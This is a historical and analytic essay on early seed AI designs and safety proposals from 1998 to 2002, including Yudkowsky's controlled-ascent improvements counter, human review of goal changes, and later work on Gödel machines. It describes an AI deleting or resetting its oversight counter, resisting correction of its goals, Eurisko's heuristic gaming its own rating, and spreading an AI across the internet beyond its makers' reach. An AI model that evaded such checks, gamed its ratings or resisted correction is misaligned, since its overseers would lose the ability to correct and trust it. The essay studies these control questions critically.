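Yudkowsky illustrated the second epoch of understanding with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. A program can keep the items side by side in memory, or scatter them and store the location of the next item with each one. An AI in the second epoch would understand what the two versions have in common. He thought this was already beyond the AI of 2002, at least if it had to work this out by itself.

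Programs that rely on search get stuck in the second epoch of self-improvement. If each further improvement takes ten times as much searching as the last, a computer a thousand times faster will find only three more. Such a program can also find only the kinds of improvement that its search covers. An AI gets past these limits in the third epoch because it understands programming well enough to see many possibilities at any moment, but it still depends on people for major advances.

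The sequences are separate, so an AI could be further along in one than in another. For instance, an AI that has reached the third epoch of understanding can invent algorithms, but they may not be any good. The programmers might still do better work, or much more of it.

Another sequence describes stages of overall intelligence. "Tool-level" AI does what its programmers specify or learns in a single domain. "Prehuman" AI has some recognizable parts of a mind, like a general kitchen robot rather than a toaster oven. "Infrahuman" AI has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially inferior overall, and people who talk to it recognize that they are talking to a mind.

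The epochs are more useful than a single date for "self-improving AI" because they let people describe what a system can do and what it still needs from its programmers. But Yudkowsky didn't say how long any epoch would last or what would move an AI from one to the next. He also stopped each sequence just before the AI could manage without people, explaining that the field considered the subject taboo. It is easy to infer the missing stages, in which the AI would match the programmers' contribution, then exceed it, and finally keep finding new kinds of improvement without human help.

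### When the knowledge is not in the code

The fourth epoch of understanding requires the AI to know what a piece of code does, how that affects its thinking, and how improving that kind of thinking makes it more intelligent.

The first step is the problem of the two Fibonacci programs. For the second, Yudkowsky suggested simple measures, such as how quickly the AI recalls a concept and how useful the concept is. The third step requires a theory of intelligence, which an AI can't get just by reading its code, any more than a person can learn to build a bicycle from the fact that bicycles consist of atoms. Yudkowsky himself used this comparison against other researchers. The AI could start from its makers' theory, but if that theory was wrong, the AI's understanding of itself would be wrong too.

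An AI would find it harder to understand itself if most of its intelligence were in what it had learned rather than in its code. De Garis's team could not explain how its evolved line detector worked, although the rules for growing it were simple. An AI made of such modules could read every rule in its program without learning how its own vision worked.

Yudkowsky's design had a similar division between the code, which programmers would write, and the concepts, which the AI would learn. His description of the fourth epoch includes stored data as well as source code, and he listed inspecting one's own concepts as an advantage AIs could have over people. But he told Goertzel that an AI shouldn't begin by taking its concepts apart and working on their insides, though this might be a useful additional ability.

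Whether a seed AI could read and rewrite its own concepts depends on the form they take. It could easily read and adjust a concept like Yudkowsky's "red", which is only a cluster of colors. If useful concepts turn out to be millions of connection strengths instead, a sense for code would miss them, because they wouldn't be in the code. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky mentioned "self-opaque neural nets", networks that can't see their own workings, but he did not discuss them as an obstacle to self-improvement. He listed them as an assumption that would be convenient for safety designers, since such an AI would be less able to rewrite its own goals, but that they shouldn't rely on.

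An AI could improve itself even if its knowledge were opaque. It could rewrite its learning procedure, train a new copy, and keep the change if the copy did better. This takes much less self-understanding but far more computing power, since testing each idea requires training a new copy. It is partly a return to the trial and error that Yudkowsky wanted to leave behind, although an intelligent designer would still choose what to try. Whether an AI could improve itself this way became a much more important question after 2002, when large neural networks came to dominate the field.

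### Whether AI would pause at the human level

Yudkowsky believed that an AI which kept improving would not stay at the human level for long. He had argued in 1998 against a ceiling at that level, and in 2002 he added that people see human-level intelligence around them because they are the first species intelligent enough to study the question. Any such species would find itself the most intelligent it knew of, even if much higher intelligence were possible. He also argued that even if evolution had reached a limit with neurons, it would be a remarkable coincidence if programmers working with transistors reached the same limit.

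Yudkowsky also expected an AI's abilities to be very uneven. An AI with a sense for code might program better than people while still being worse at most other things. He called human-equivalent AI a "chimera", meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid. An AI could be below or above people overall, but he saw no reason for it to settle at a human balance of abilities.

Yudkowsky also argued from the growth of hardware. He estimated that the brain's prefrontal capacity grew sixfold over the five million years before modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows that much in 3.9 years. An AI with impressive results might also attract money for hundreds of times as much hardware. Hanson had argued that progress is social, and Yudkowsky in effect replied that people cooperate because they can't combine into one larger brain. He wrote that six humans have a fair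 advantage over one human, but one human has a "tremendous advantage" over six chimpanzees.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that if people could write an AI as intelligent as themselves, it would be prejudice to insist that this AI could never learn to improve its own code. That is right, but a jump would still depend on the AI's advantages, such as speed, and on whether each improvement makes enough others possible. He compared the improvements to a row of dominoes, whose arrangement matters more than the first push. He admitted that nobody knew how intelligent an AI had to be before the whole row would fall, or how fast it would fall. In 2001 he had written that he knew of many abilities that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but not which of them were necessary.

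Yudkowsky's argument works well against the idea that intelligence has a natural ceiling at the human level. It is weaker against the idea that progress would slow there, because the human level is not an arbitrary point for a machine that people build and teach. Under his plan, programmers would do most of the early work and then teach the AI until its skills matched theirs. They would have less to teach as the AI approached their level, so one source of its progress would shrink just as it needed to rely on itself. The uneven abilities he predicted could also slow it down. An AI that programs brilliantly but judges badly which experiments are worth running might have to wait for people to choose them.

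## Where safety entered the designs, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky's first design for a seed AI left the question of its goals until last. The table of contents of the unfinished draft, which he announced in September 1998, ended with "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". By August 2001 he had made safety a condition for letting the AI rewrite itself. In those three years he changed his mind about how an AI should get its goals, but he never thought people could control a superhuman AI by force.

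### No Asimov Laws

Isaac Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky called built-in rules like these "coercions" because programmers impose them without giving the AI a reason to accept them. He thought an AI with irrational rules would become irrational in ways nobody expected. The draft's Prime Directive was therefore to keep "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" out of the AI.

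Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, called this directive "really silly" and asked how anyone could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that it might be unachievable, but he wanted designers never to violate it on purpose. Put more plainly, he wanted them to avoid coercions and lies, check all the reasoning about goals three times, make sure the AI knew it could be wrong, and otherwise let it make up its own mind.

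In February 1999 Yudkowsky explained to the philosopher Nick Bostrom how an AI could do this without any goals to start from. The AI considers two possibilities: either something is worth doing or nothing is. If nothing is, all its choices are equally good. Suppose that if something is worth doing, action A would be 5 points better than action B, and that p is the probability that something is. The expected advantage of A is

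```
p × 5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 5p
```

This is above zero unless p is exactly zero, so the AI should choose A even if it isn't sure that anything matters.

The calculation doesn't show where the 5 points come from. In a message two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that the draft had based them on the advantage of superintelligence over present intelligence. A smarter mind would be more useful for reaching the true goal, whatever it was. This gives an AI a reason to become more intelligent but not to care about people. Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that an AI with the initial goal "make humans happy" would work out its own value for that goal, probably but not necessarily a positive one.

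Bostrom preferred to give the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and to let it change its goals only once it knew exactly what it was doing. Yudkowsky feared that a built-in goal would conflict with the AI's own conclusions. To show the danger, he imagined two AIs redesigning their goal systems. The first has a built-in goal of maximizing joy, with no reason attached, so it might treat the goal as a leftover from the old design and drop it. The second has worked out a similar goal from its knowledge and could work it out again.

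The danger to unexplained goals is real, but Yudkowsky decided how both AIs would behave in this thought experiment. He had also realized that same day that his own goal system design was a mistake, and that the AI would probably have replaced it early on.

### A tool instead of a mind

In late 1998 Billy Brown, who would later suggest a set of programming tools for the codic cortex, had asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He agreed that no group of people could impose lasting constraints on such a complex self-modifying system. But he thought that creating a sentient AI that enhances itself was "extremely dangerous", and that people would first have to solve the problem of consciousness. He proposed three changes to the 1998 design:

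- The AI would have a single top-level goal and stop running once it had achieved it.
- Its domdules could exchange information, but none of them would think about thinking.
- It could write and modify other programs, but not its own code while it was running.

Brown expected this to produce a powerful tool that people could build much sooner than a seed AI, though it would improve more slowly. They might then use it to enhance humans before any AI could take over the world.

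Yudkowsky replied that someone would build a seed AI eventually, so what mattered was who did it and when. He thought people could create intelligence without first explaining consciousness. He also argued that Brown wanted to remove the features that make an AI useful. Even an AI with one goal needs subgoals to solve a problem in parts, and an AI that can't observe itself can't learn which of its methods work. Brown hoped for a machine intelligent enough to be useful but not enough to become self-aware, and Yudkowsky pointed out that self-awareness might come first. He added that he would trust an AI over any human, including himself.

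Yudkowsky's reply works better against the first two changes than against the third, because an AI can study its own code and propose a change for a person to install. He considered this arrangement, and his only objection was that an AI without self-knowledge could not document its changes well enough for people to understand them. That objection does not apply to an AI that has self-knowledge but may not install changes.

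Brown's plan had a different weakness, because he wanted to use the tool to write better AIs. If people ran each new AI and asked it to write the next, the improvements could still build on one another. Having people install each AI would make this safer only if they understood what they were installing.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a similar check on changes to an AI's goal system. He quoted an unpublished section of his draft in which the AI has a human look over any such change, because an AI that mistakenly changed its goals would not want to change them back. The AI was to keep this and other precautions until it became superintelligent, and was not to plan the conditions for dropping them. Yudkowsky admitted that this came "perilously close" to an absolute command.

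### Friendliness before machine code

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave the programmers a larger part in setting the AI's goals, though still not through fixed rules. The AI would treat its top-level goals as estimates, and the programmers' statements as evidence of what those goals should be. Suppose programmers tell an AI to cure as many patients as possible, then realize that it should also avoid very painful treatments. An AI that took the first instruction as final would have a reason to resist the correction, because it would cure fewer patients afterward. Yudkowsky's AI would instead treat the correction as better information about what its goal should be.

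The AI would also have to learn how its information could be wrong. For example, if a programmer typed "You have been Fierndly" and then corrected the spelling, the AI could learn to distinguish what she typed from what she meant. Later it would learn that her beliefs could be mistaken, and finally that she could have made mistakes in designing its goal system. Yudkowsky called the mechanisms for learning and correcting goals the "structure" of Friendliness, and what the AI knew about right and wrong the "content" of Friendliness.

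This distinction explains why Yudkowsky's August 2001 milestones required only the structure to be complete before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or showed significant creativity in modeling itself, whichever came first. Once the AI ran on code it had created, people would find it much harder to repair a faulty goal system from outside. The content could come later, since even a fairly early AI could have the whole structure.

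The same caution led him to assume that a hard takeoff could begin in either of the first two development stages. But for planning the work, he thought it cautious to assume that humanlike intelligence would take an enormous effort and arrive only in the third. The two assumptions are compatible because the first concerns how early safeguards should be in place, and the second concerns how much work to plan for.

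Yudkowsky recommended a looser schedule to companies that thought their AI might eventually exceed human intelligence. He advised them to add each part of the structure one step before the AI needed it, and to teach the AI the 10 percent of the content that would produce 90 percent of the effect. He accepted that a company would not want its data-mining program to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. The Singularity Institute, as a nonprofit, would instead give its AI as much Friendliness as it could use at each level of intelligence.

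### Controlled ascent

A schedule of this kind fails if the AI improves faster than its programmers expect. Yudkowsky thought the timing of a takeoff would depend on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting code, neither of which depends on how much it has learned about Friendliness. He therefore proposed "controlled ascent", in which an AI that could take off delays doing so while its programmers catch up.

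The simplest version was an "improvements counter". In his example, a program like Eurisko makes about 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day, such as creating a heuristic or adjusting a setting. The counter records how many it has made since a programmer last checked it:

| Unchecked improvements | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The program alerts the programmers |
| 50,000 | It stops improving itself but keeps running |
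| 51,000 | It saves its work and shuts down |

At the normal rate, the programmers could take a two-week vacation and return to only 14,000 unchecked improvements. If the program suddenly sped up, the counter would stop it within 50,000 improvements, however little time that took. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

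He acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, and that an AI might delete the counter as a bug. Eurisko's history suggests that a program that can edit its records might also reset its counter without intending to escape control. One of Eurisko's heuristics had raised its own rating by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

A more mature AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, so it would need its own reason to stop. Yudkowsky planned to teach it that improvement is desirable because it should lead to a Friendlier AI, but that too much improvement without guidance might lead to a less Friendly one. In his example, the value of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second. The AI would not undo its earlier improvements, because only additional ones would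 be undesirable.

This might work for an AI that already accepts its programmers' guidance, but it can't make an AI accept that guidance. It would also stop being useful once the AI could predict everything the programmers might tell it. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. If the news might cause a panic, he wanted the project to tell only the Institute's adviser on Friendliness, who was to tell nobody else, which would have given the people with most at stake no chance to object.

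Yudkowsky found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk before Lenat switched it on. Physicists on the Manhattan Project took seriously a tiny chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and wrote a paper to show that it couldn't. The comparison is a little unfair to Lenat, because nobody had equations for the growth of intelligence like those the physicists had for heat and nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky's counter was a sensible response to that ignorance because it required no theory of when a takeoff would begin.

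### A tenth of the effort

In February 2002, Simon McClenahan described Friendliness and self-improvement as separate applications that programmers could build on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI needed all three. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort, self-improvement 10 percent and Friendliness 10 percent.

This was a guess about how much work each part would take, not how important it was, and the categories overlap. An AI needs to reason about people's intentions to understand what a programmer meant by "Friendly", and much of that ability would belong to the 80 percent. The estimate is still hard to defend. Yudkowsky believed that an unfriendly superhuman AI loose on the internet would be a total loss for humanity, and in 2001 he called his solution to the deepest part of the problem "very tentative". He had little basis for expecting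 it to take no more work than self-improvement.

Yudkowsky later judged himself harshly for this period. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had not said "Stop" in 2001, even after noticing the problem of Friendliness. He thought this was mainly because, if he had, he could no longer have said he was ready to start coding.

### Goertzel and Voss on their own systems

Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but his own plans were more relaxed about safety. In April 2001 he summarized Friendly AI as leaving unchanged the part of an AI's code that requires it to be friendly to people. Yudkowsky had been arguing against such protected code since 1998, and wanted an AI to be able to correct even its goal system.

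Webmind's "happiness" came from happy users, discoveries and the reward button. The first gave it a reason to please people, but the three sources could conflict. If discoveries counted for enough, the system might pursue them at its users' expense, and if it could rewrite its code, it might raise its happiness directly. Goertzel's manual adjustments might have corrected such faults, but he meant to automate them eventually.

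Goertzel expected the takeoff to last years, which would have given people time to notice problems. But he also planned to spread Webmind's work across the internet, which would have made the system harder to stop. A week after the company closed, he wrote that if no investor appeared, his team might finish the AI in its spare time and "unleash it upon the Net".

More than four years after he founded his company, Voss (2006) asked whether people should welcome general AI or fear it. He found it frightening that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage, for example with biotechnology, and thought general AI could provide tools to prevent disasters. This argument supports building such a machine but doesn't cover how to make the machine itself safe. De Garis took the danger more seriously than either man and warned that he expected a war over it, but he proposed no safeguard.

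### What the safeguards needed from a program

By 2001, the treatment of safety had grown from a paragraph in a plan to *Creating Friendly AI*, which is nearly as long as a book. But the Institute had no AI in which to test the proposals. The closest thing to a working safeguard was the small protected layer that Lenat had added to Eurisko.

| Safeguard | What the program would have needed |
|---|---|
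| Interim goals | The ability to reason about goals in general, and enough knowledge to reach good ones |
| Human review of changes to goals | A way to tell which changes to its code would affect its goals |
| Brown's tool | The ability to write useful programs with a single goal and little self-knowledge |
| Improvements counter | A definition of an improvement, and a counter the program would not alter |
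| Controlled ascent as a goal | Goals it treats as estimates, and a belief that it could go wrong without guidance |
| Complete structure of Friendliness | Knowledge of its own design and of how its makers' mistakes could have affected it |
| Webmind's happiness | A reliable way to tell whether its users were happy |

Programmers could have written the counter in 2001. Yudkowsky considered it an ordinary programming problem and recommended it for every self-improving system, however primitive. He also thought any existing AI with explicitly stated goals could treat those goals as estimates, though a primitive program would understand very little of what its programmers told it.

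The complete structure was far more demanding. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers could build it only into an AI that knew about its own source code and where that code came from. The safeguard therefore required considerable self-knowledge, which the AI would also need to start rewriting itself. The programmers would have to finish the structure after the AI understood its own design well enough to see that the design might be wrong, but before it understood enough to change the design without them. Nobody knew whether there would be such an interval or how long it would last.

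## How the feasibility claims were judged, at the time and later

Most people who judged these projects never considered the safeguards, because they doubted that the machines would ever exist. Some thought general AI was impossible, or at least a confused idea. Others thought it was possible but too complex for a small team to write by hand, and some objected only to the dates. Critics often failed to separate these doubts, although evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. A missed deadline shows that a team's schedule was wrong, but its design may still be good, and a bad design doesn't prove that no good one exists.

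### The forecasts and what happened

None of the designers had what they forecast by the date they gave.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis: an artificial brain with a billion neurons | 1990s | 2001 | His machine had room for 75 million, and his team was still evolving single modules |
| Intelligenesis: first full release of Webmind | April 1999 | End of 1999 | The team had started rewriting the core |
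| Real AI Institute: a "baby digital mind" on its website | 2001 | March 2002 | It had not appeared |
| Webmind: a finished AI Engine | By April 2001 | Mid-2002 | The company had closed, and its former staff were rebuilding the engine |
| Yudkowsky: most optimistic date for Elisson | March 1999 | 2006 | No seed AI existed |
| Yudkowsky: target date for the Singularity | January 2000 | 2010 | The Institute had canceled Flare, and no seed AI existed |
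| Yudkowsky: most likely date for the Singularity | October 2001 | 2008 to 2010 | No seed AI existed |
| Voss: general intelligence on the hardware of 2002 | 2002 | No date | In late 2004 his company was still working on low animal intelligence |

Some of these forecasts came with conditions. Yudkowsky's 2010 date assumed that work would start soon, and Webmind had scheduled its engine for mid-2002 before an investor withdrew. But lack of money can't explain every delay, because Intelligenesis missed its 1999 date during the boom, when investors were offering it more money than it wanted.

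Yudkowsky's predicted dates for transcendent AI moved earlier even though nobody was writing the AI. In March 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend human intelligence, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By October 2001 he described a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020. He attributed the earlier peak partly to the existence of the Singularity Institute, but the Institute had very little money and no AI program.

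These failures are strong evidence against the dates but weaker evidence about whether a small team could build a mind by hand, because the Institute never tried. Webmind did try, with up to 50 people working on the AI, and produced a system that was too slow to teach.

### Academic researchers

On 18 April 2001, the Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, and Yudkowsky hoped for comments from AI researchers. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, published in Wired News the next morning, McCullagh (2001) reported that academics didn't seem interested. One well-known researcher, whom he didn't name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy of the University of Washington, an editor at the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, was not worried about whether AI would be friendly, because he thought that would be easy compared with building even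 a reasonably intelligent system.

Two replies to a reporter are a small sample, and unless the researchers had seen the 750K text in advance, they had less than a day to read it. It was fair to demand running code from a group that said it could build a mind. Yudkowsky told McCullagh that the Institute had "something that is pretty near the code level", yet a year later he described his theory of intelligence as descriptive rather than constructive. Halevy doubted that general AI was near, but he didn't dispute that it was possible. His conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because general AI could be very hard to build and also hard to make safe.

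McCullagh also cited the philosopher John Searle, who argues that a computer only manipulates symbols and doesn't understand what they mean. Searle's argument is about understanding, so even if he is right, a program that understands nothing might still rewrite itself and outperform people.

Academic reviews of the designs are hard to find. Reschke, who reviewed Goertzel's book for a journal of social simulation, admired it as the work of "one exceptional thinker" but did not judge whether Webmind could have become intelligent. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, published *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice of the 2002 theory paper, but Yudkowsky wrote the notice himself.

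Most of the people Hanson invited to discuss the Singularity in 1998 did not comment. Their silence is hard to interpret, since they may have found the idea foolish or may have been busy. Hanson also had not asked them about a seed AI design.

### The press and investors

McCullagh was skeptical of Yudkowsky, noting that Yudkowsky had done endless theorizing but little programming, and that people had been saying for 40 years that AI was a decade or less away. Webmind got friendlier coverage. Rogers repeated the company's claim that its software could process unlimited text and numbers as a human mind would, and quoted no outside expert. In *Artificial IQ*, Sherwood (2000) wrote in a Princeton newspaper that the team was raising Webmind much as parents raise a child, while the programmers were still rebuilding the engine.

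The coverage mattered because it reached potential investors. The Wall Street Journal column had kept the company going in 1998, but a later New York Times article did not bring in enough money to secure it. Goertzel thought most of these early investors were betting on clever people, not on a theory of mind. One said that whether the software would work depended on what "work" meant, but that it would surely do something interesting. Goertzel compared such investors to 1960s record executives who didn't understand rock music but signed any band that seemed to be doing something new. The exceptions included Frank Mosca, a psychologist with his own theory of the mind.

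An investor can reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would pay enough, so the money these people invested is poor evidence that they thought the design was feasible. After the crash, when investors wanted safer investments, Goertzel looked for backers among people he had met at Extro 5, an Extropian conference.

Voss's company had a similar problem. In a 2004 essay, his colleague Justin Corwin tried to explain to potential investors why AI would be worth paying for. He argued that it would create its own industries, as electric power had, but he would not invent products to make the case more attractive. Yudkowsky predicted that the essay would raise little money. He also warned that people who spend their time persuading investors start to believe whatever investors need to hear. Corwin had described years of gradual, profitable progress and had not mentioned recursive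 self-improvement, which might cut that period short.

### Readers on the mailing lists

Few of the Extropians who wrote about the Singularity doubted that superhuman AI was possible. They argued about when it would come and whether Yudkowsky could build it. Hanson and Fehlinger raised the most detailed objections. Hanson questioned the speed of self-improvement, and Fehlinger thought the five-level theory was based too little on the brain.

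In October 2000, Andrew Lias called it "rather foolish" to assert that an intelligence explosion would happen before any given date. He said it might come by 2020, in 2520, or the next day if some obscure line of research succeeded. He also said AI researchers had embarrassed themselves with confident dates so often that many outsiders considered the field a joke, regardless of any particular project's merits. Eugene Leitl replied that people could still assign probabilities. His own estimate peaked slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if the explosion hadn't happened by 2050.

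Leitl believed in the Singularity but had no patience with Yudkowsky's plans for it. A month earlier he had told Yudkowsky to "show us the money" and stop describing how wonderful the "sysop", the superintelligence that was supposed to look after everyone, would be. Yudkowsky answered that he had no responsibility to convince Leitl of anything. He was right, but his nonprofit planned to rely on donations, so it had to convince some people.

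Adrian Tymes had a more practical doubt. He had offered to help program part of the plan, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were ready, and in April 2001 he was still waiting. Tymes said from his experience building complex systems that a project needs notes detailed enough for someone else to build from. Yudkowsky replied that work on Flare could not start without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he had been too busy with Friendly AI. This exchange was better evidence against the 2010 target than arguments about the nature of intelligence were.

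Other readers accepted the forecasts without questioning them. When Yudkowsky gave his dates in March 1999, a member named den Otter concluded that they needed a spacecraft to escape. In October 2000, another reader suggested that a secret American agency might already have near-human-level AI, and a third brought up de Garis in reply.

### Yudkowsky rejects his early designs

By December 2004, Yudkowsky had abandoned the approach behind his own designs. He wrote that he missed the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He had come to believe that an AI would be Friendly only if its makers deliberately made it so, using only algorithms whose success they could explain. He also thought every part had to fit into one complete theory, whereas in 2001 he had blamed AI's failures on the search for a single principle.

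He also wanted to avoid "probabilistic self-modification", in which an AI makes changes that are only likely to be right. Even if each change has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the AI's goals intact, the goals have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 independent changes. A seed AI that rewrote itself by trial and error, as Eurisko had, could not meet this standard.

Yudkowsky traced one of his mistakes, the belief that any superintelligence would be benevolent, to his upbringing. His parents and others had often told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about people, and in arguing against them he had persuaded himself that the belief was true.

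Yudkowsky rejected the design mainly because it was unsafe, not because he had decided it could not work. He still expected a fast takeoff and thought a few people might be enough. When Corwin argued that AI was too large a problem for a few people with no money, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. This is a good reply, but it counts equally against Yudkowsky's own early schedules.

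Yudkowsky later applied the rule to dates as well. In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that the arrival of strongly self-improving AI could not be "known to be near, nor known to be far". Lias had told the Extropians something similar in 2000.

Horgan, a science writer, found Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous and had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can learn what AI will do by psychoanalyzing the people who make predictions about it. He was right, though in 2004 he had himself explained academics' caution by their psychology, saying that they had "only a limited supply of daring" and used it all up on human-level AI. He gave Horgan a better argument from computer chess. Progress in chess programs had not slowed after they reached human level.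 It should have slowed if people could improve AI only up to their own level.

### Goertzel's view and Wei Dai's question

Goertzel still believed in his design after giving up his schedule. A week after Webmind closed, he admitted that he had begun with no experience of large-scale software engineering, and wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start. He feared becoming the AI equivalent of Charles Babbage, the 19th-century inventor who designed a mechanical computer too complicated for him to build. The comparison holds only if Webmind's design was sound, which nobody had been able to test.

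In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel recalled that many researchers had once thought general AI was a couple of hundred years away, and said that most now expected it within a century. This was his impression, not a survey result. If he was right, researchers had moved closer to his view that general AI was possible, but that shift does not support his claim that Webmind was three-quarters finished in 2001.

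The Singularity Institute later made Goertzel its director of research. Around 2010 Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, read Goertzel's account of Webmind and wrote on LessWrong that it made him more puzzled by the appointment. Goertzel had believed he was close to finishing a general AI, and Dai saw no sign that he had since come to share Yudkowsky's fears. Dai joked that Goertzel must have caused the stock market crash, on the reasoning that if a finished Webmind would have killed everyone, anyone alive to read about it should expect to find that something had stopped it.

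Dai also recalled that Yudkowsky had written in January 2005 that everyone would die if Goertzel's next system, Novamente, succeeded. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless. Asked why, he said he considered Goertzel harmless entirely because he didn't expect him to succeed, and that he considered de Garis about a hundred times more harmless. Other readers pointed out that Goertzel could help more capable people find funding. Yudkowsky's answer explains the appointment, but it relied on a judgment about feasibility that he couldn't test.

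### Szabo's case for specialized machines

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, questioned the idea of general intelligence itself. In a 2011 essay he accepted that computers had helped improve computers since the first compiler. But he pointed out that they had taken over human abilities such as arithmetic, accounting and typesetting one at a time, and that each had grown rapidly on its own. Because a modern economy rewards specialization, he expected specialized machines to outcompete any general one.

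He also argued that a learning program can learn only from an accurate simulation or from the world. Simulated evolution had produced useful electronic circuits because engineers can simulate circuits well. A program trying to evolve better versions of itself could not rely on a simulation in this way, because it would have to run each new version to find out how well it learns.

This second argument is the stronger one. It shows why self-improvement could be slow and expensive, though not that it is impossible. The argument from specialization concerns what people will buy, so it can't establish that general AI is impossible. It also leaves out the fact that human specialists are general learners who have trained for one job. Readers replied that a machine able to do whatever an ordinary person can do at a computer would transform the economy, whether or not anyone called it general. The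 later success of learned systems that handle many subjects supports their reply.

### The charge of overconfidence

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) used the early forecasts to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's current warnings special weight. Garfinkel cited the prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably cause extinction, the plan to build a transhuman AI by about the same year, and the claims for Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would let programmers solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel also quoted an essay from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky expected a successor to his 2002 theory to let a very small team of brilliant people build the AI.

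Garfinkel had not read "Coding a Transhuman AI" and had not properly read the 2002 paper. He judged both mainly by the lack of promising later work based on them, which is relevant evidence but not a study of the designs. He also described his examples as cherry-picked. A reader of his LessWrong link-post asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

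Others defended Yudkowsky by saying that he had been very young and had disowned the work. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. Garfinkel answered that 20 is not all that young, and that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes addressed his neglect of safety but not his overconfidence about building AI. Another defender argued that anyone who opens up a new subject will have a mixed record.

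Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky was overconfident around 2000. The selection of examples matters much less for that judgment than for whether to trust Yudkowsky today, where it matters a great deal. Working in a new field is a good excuse for a design that fails, but it is also a reason to give wider ranges of dates.

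## Self-improving programs after the blueprints, 2003 to 2026

By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky no longer wanted an AI to change itself when the change was only likely to be right. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had already met this standard in theory with *Gödel Machines* (2003), his design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

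### A machine that proves its improvements

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One does the ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and doesn't have to do it well. The other searches for proofs. The builders give it axioms (statements to treat as true) about the hardware, the machine's original code, its surroundings and its goal, which might be to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The searcher tests small proof-generating programs until one produces a proof that switching to a new program now will bring more reward than keeping the current one. The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

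Suppose a machine has a million steps left to run, earns a point for every problem it solves, and needs 100 steps per problem. Ignoring the time it spends on proofs, it will earn 10,000 points. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and halves the time per problem would earn 19,980. To switch, the machine must prove that switching now beats waiting, not just that 19,980 is more than 10,000, because the searcher might soon find something even better if the machine keeps its present code. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, judged by what can be proved from its axioms, the machine never accepts a small gain when it should have waited for a larger one.

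The demand for proof also makes the design impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would miss some improvements. A real machine would miss far more, because useful proofs about large programs are hard to find. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI that writes software. The tool could help or confuse the AI, depending on its training and tasks, and nobody can prove from axioms which it will do.

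Programmers improve software every day by trying changes and measuring the results, which counts against Schmidhuber's argument that people, like the machine, can't do much with a rewrite that nobody can prove useful. A proof also shows only that a rewrite serves the goal in the axioms, so if the builders leave out something they care about, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

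### Whether self-improvement has to run out

Many AI researchers doubted that a machine could keep improving itself endlessly. They called this hope the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program that tried had stalled at a low level. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a threshold of ability, which he called universality, above which a learner can keep improving without limit.

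John Storrs Hall found several reasons to doubt that a program could keep improving itself. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. A fast learner needs strong built-in assumptions, and these restrict what it can learn. Programs such as Eurisko had stopped producing new ideas. But he thought science was the best evidence that a program could keep improving. A single scientist grows old and may cling to a wrong theory, but the scientific community eventually replaces its theories, and nobody knows of a limit to what it can learn. If people can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of them.

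Hall concluded that unlimited improvement is possible but needs many AIs working at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than Vinge had feared. But Hall also pointed out that a community escapes its errors because its members start from different assumptions. A thousand copies of one AI would share the same assumptions, so they might be a much weaker community than a thousand people.

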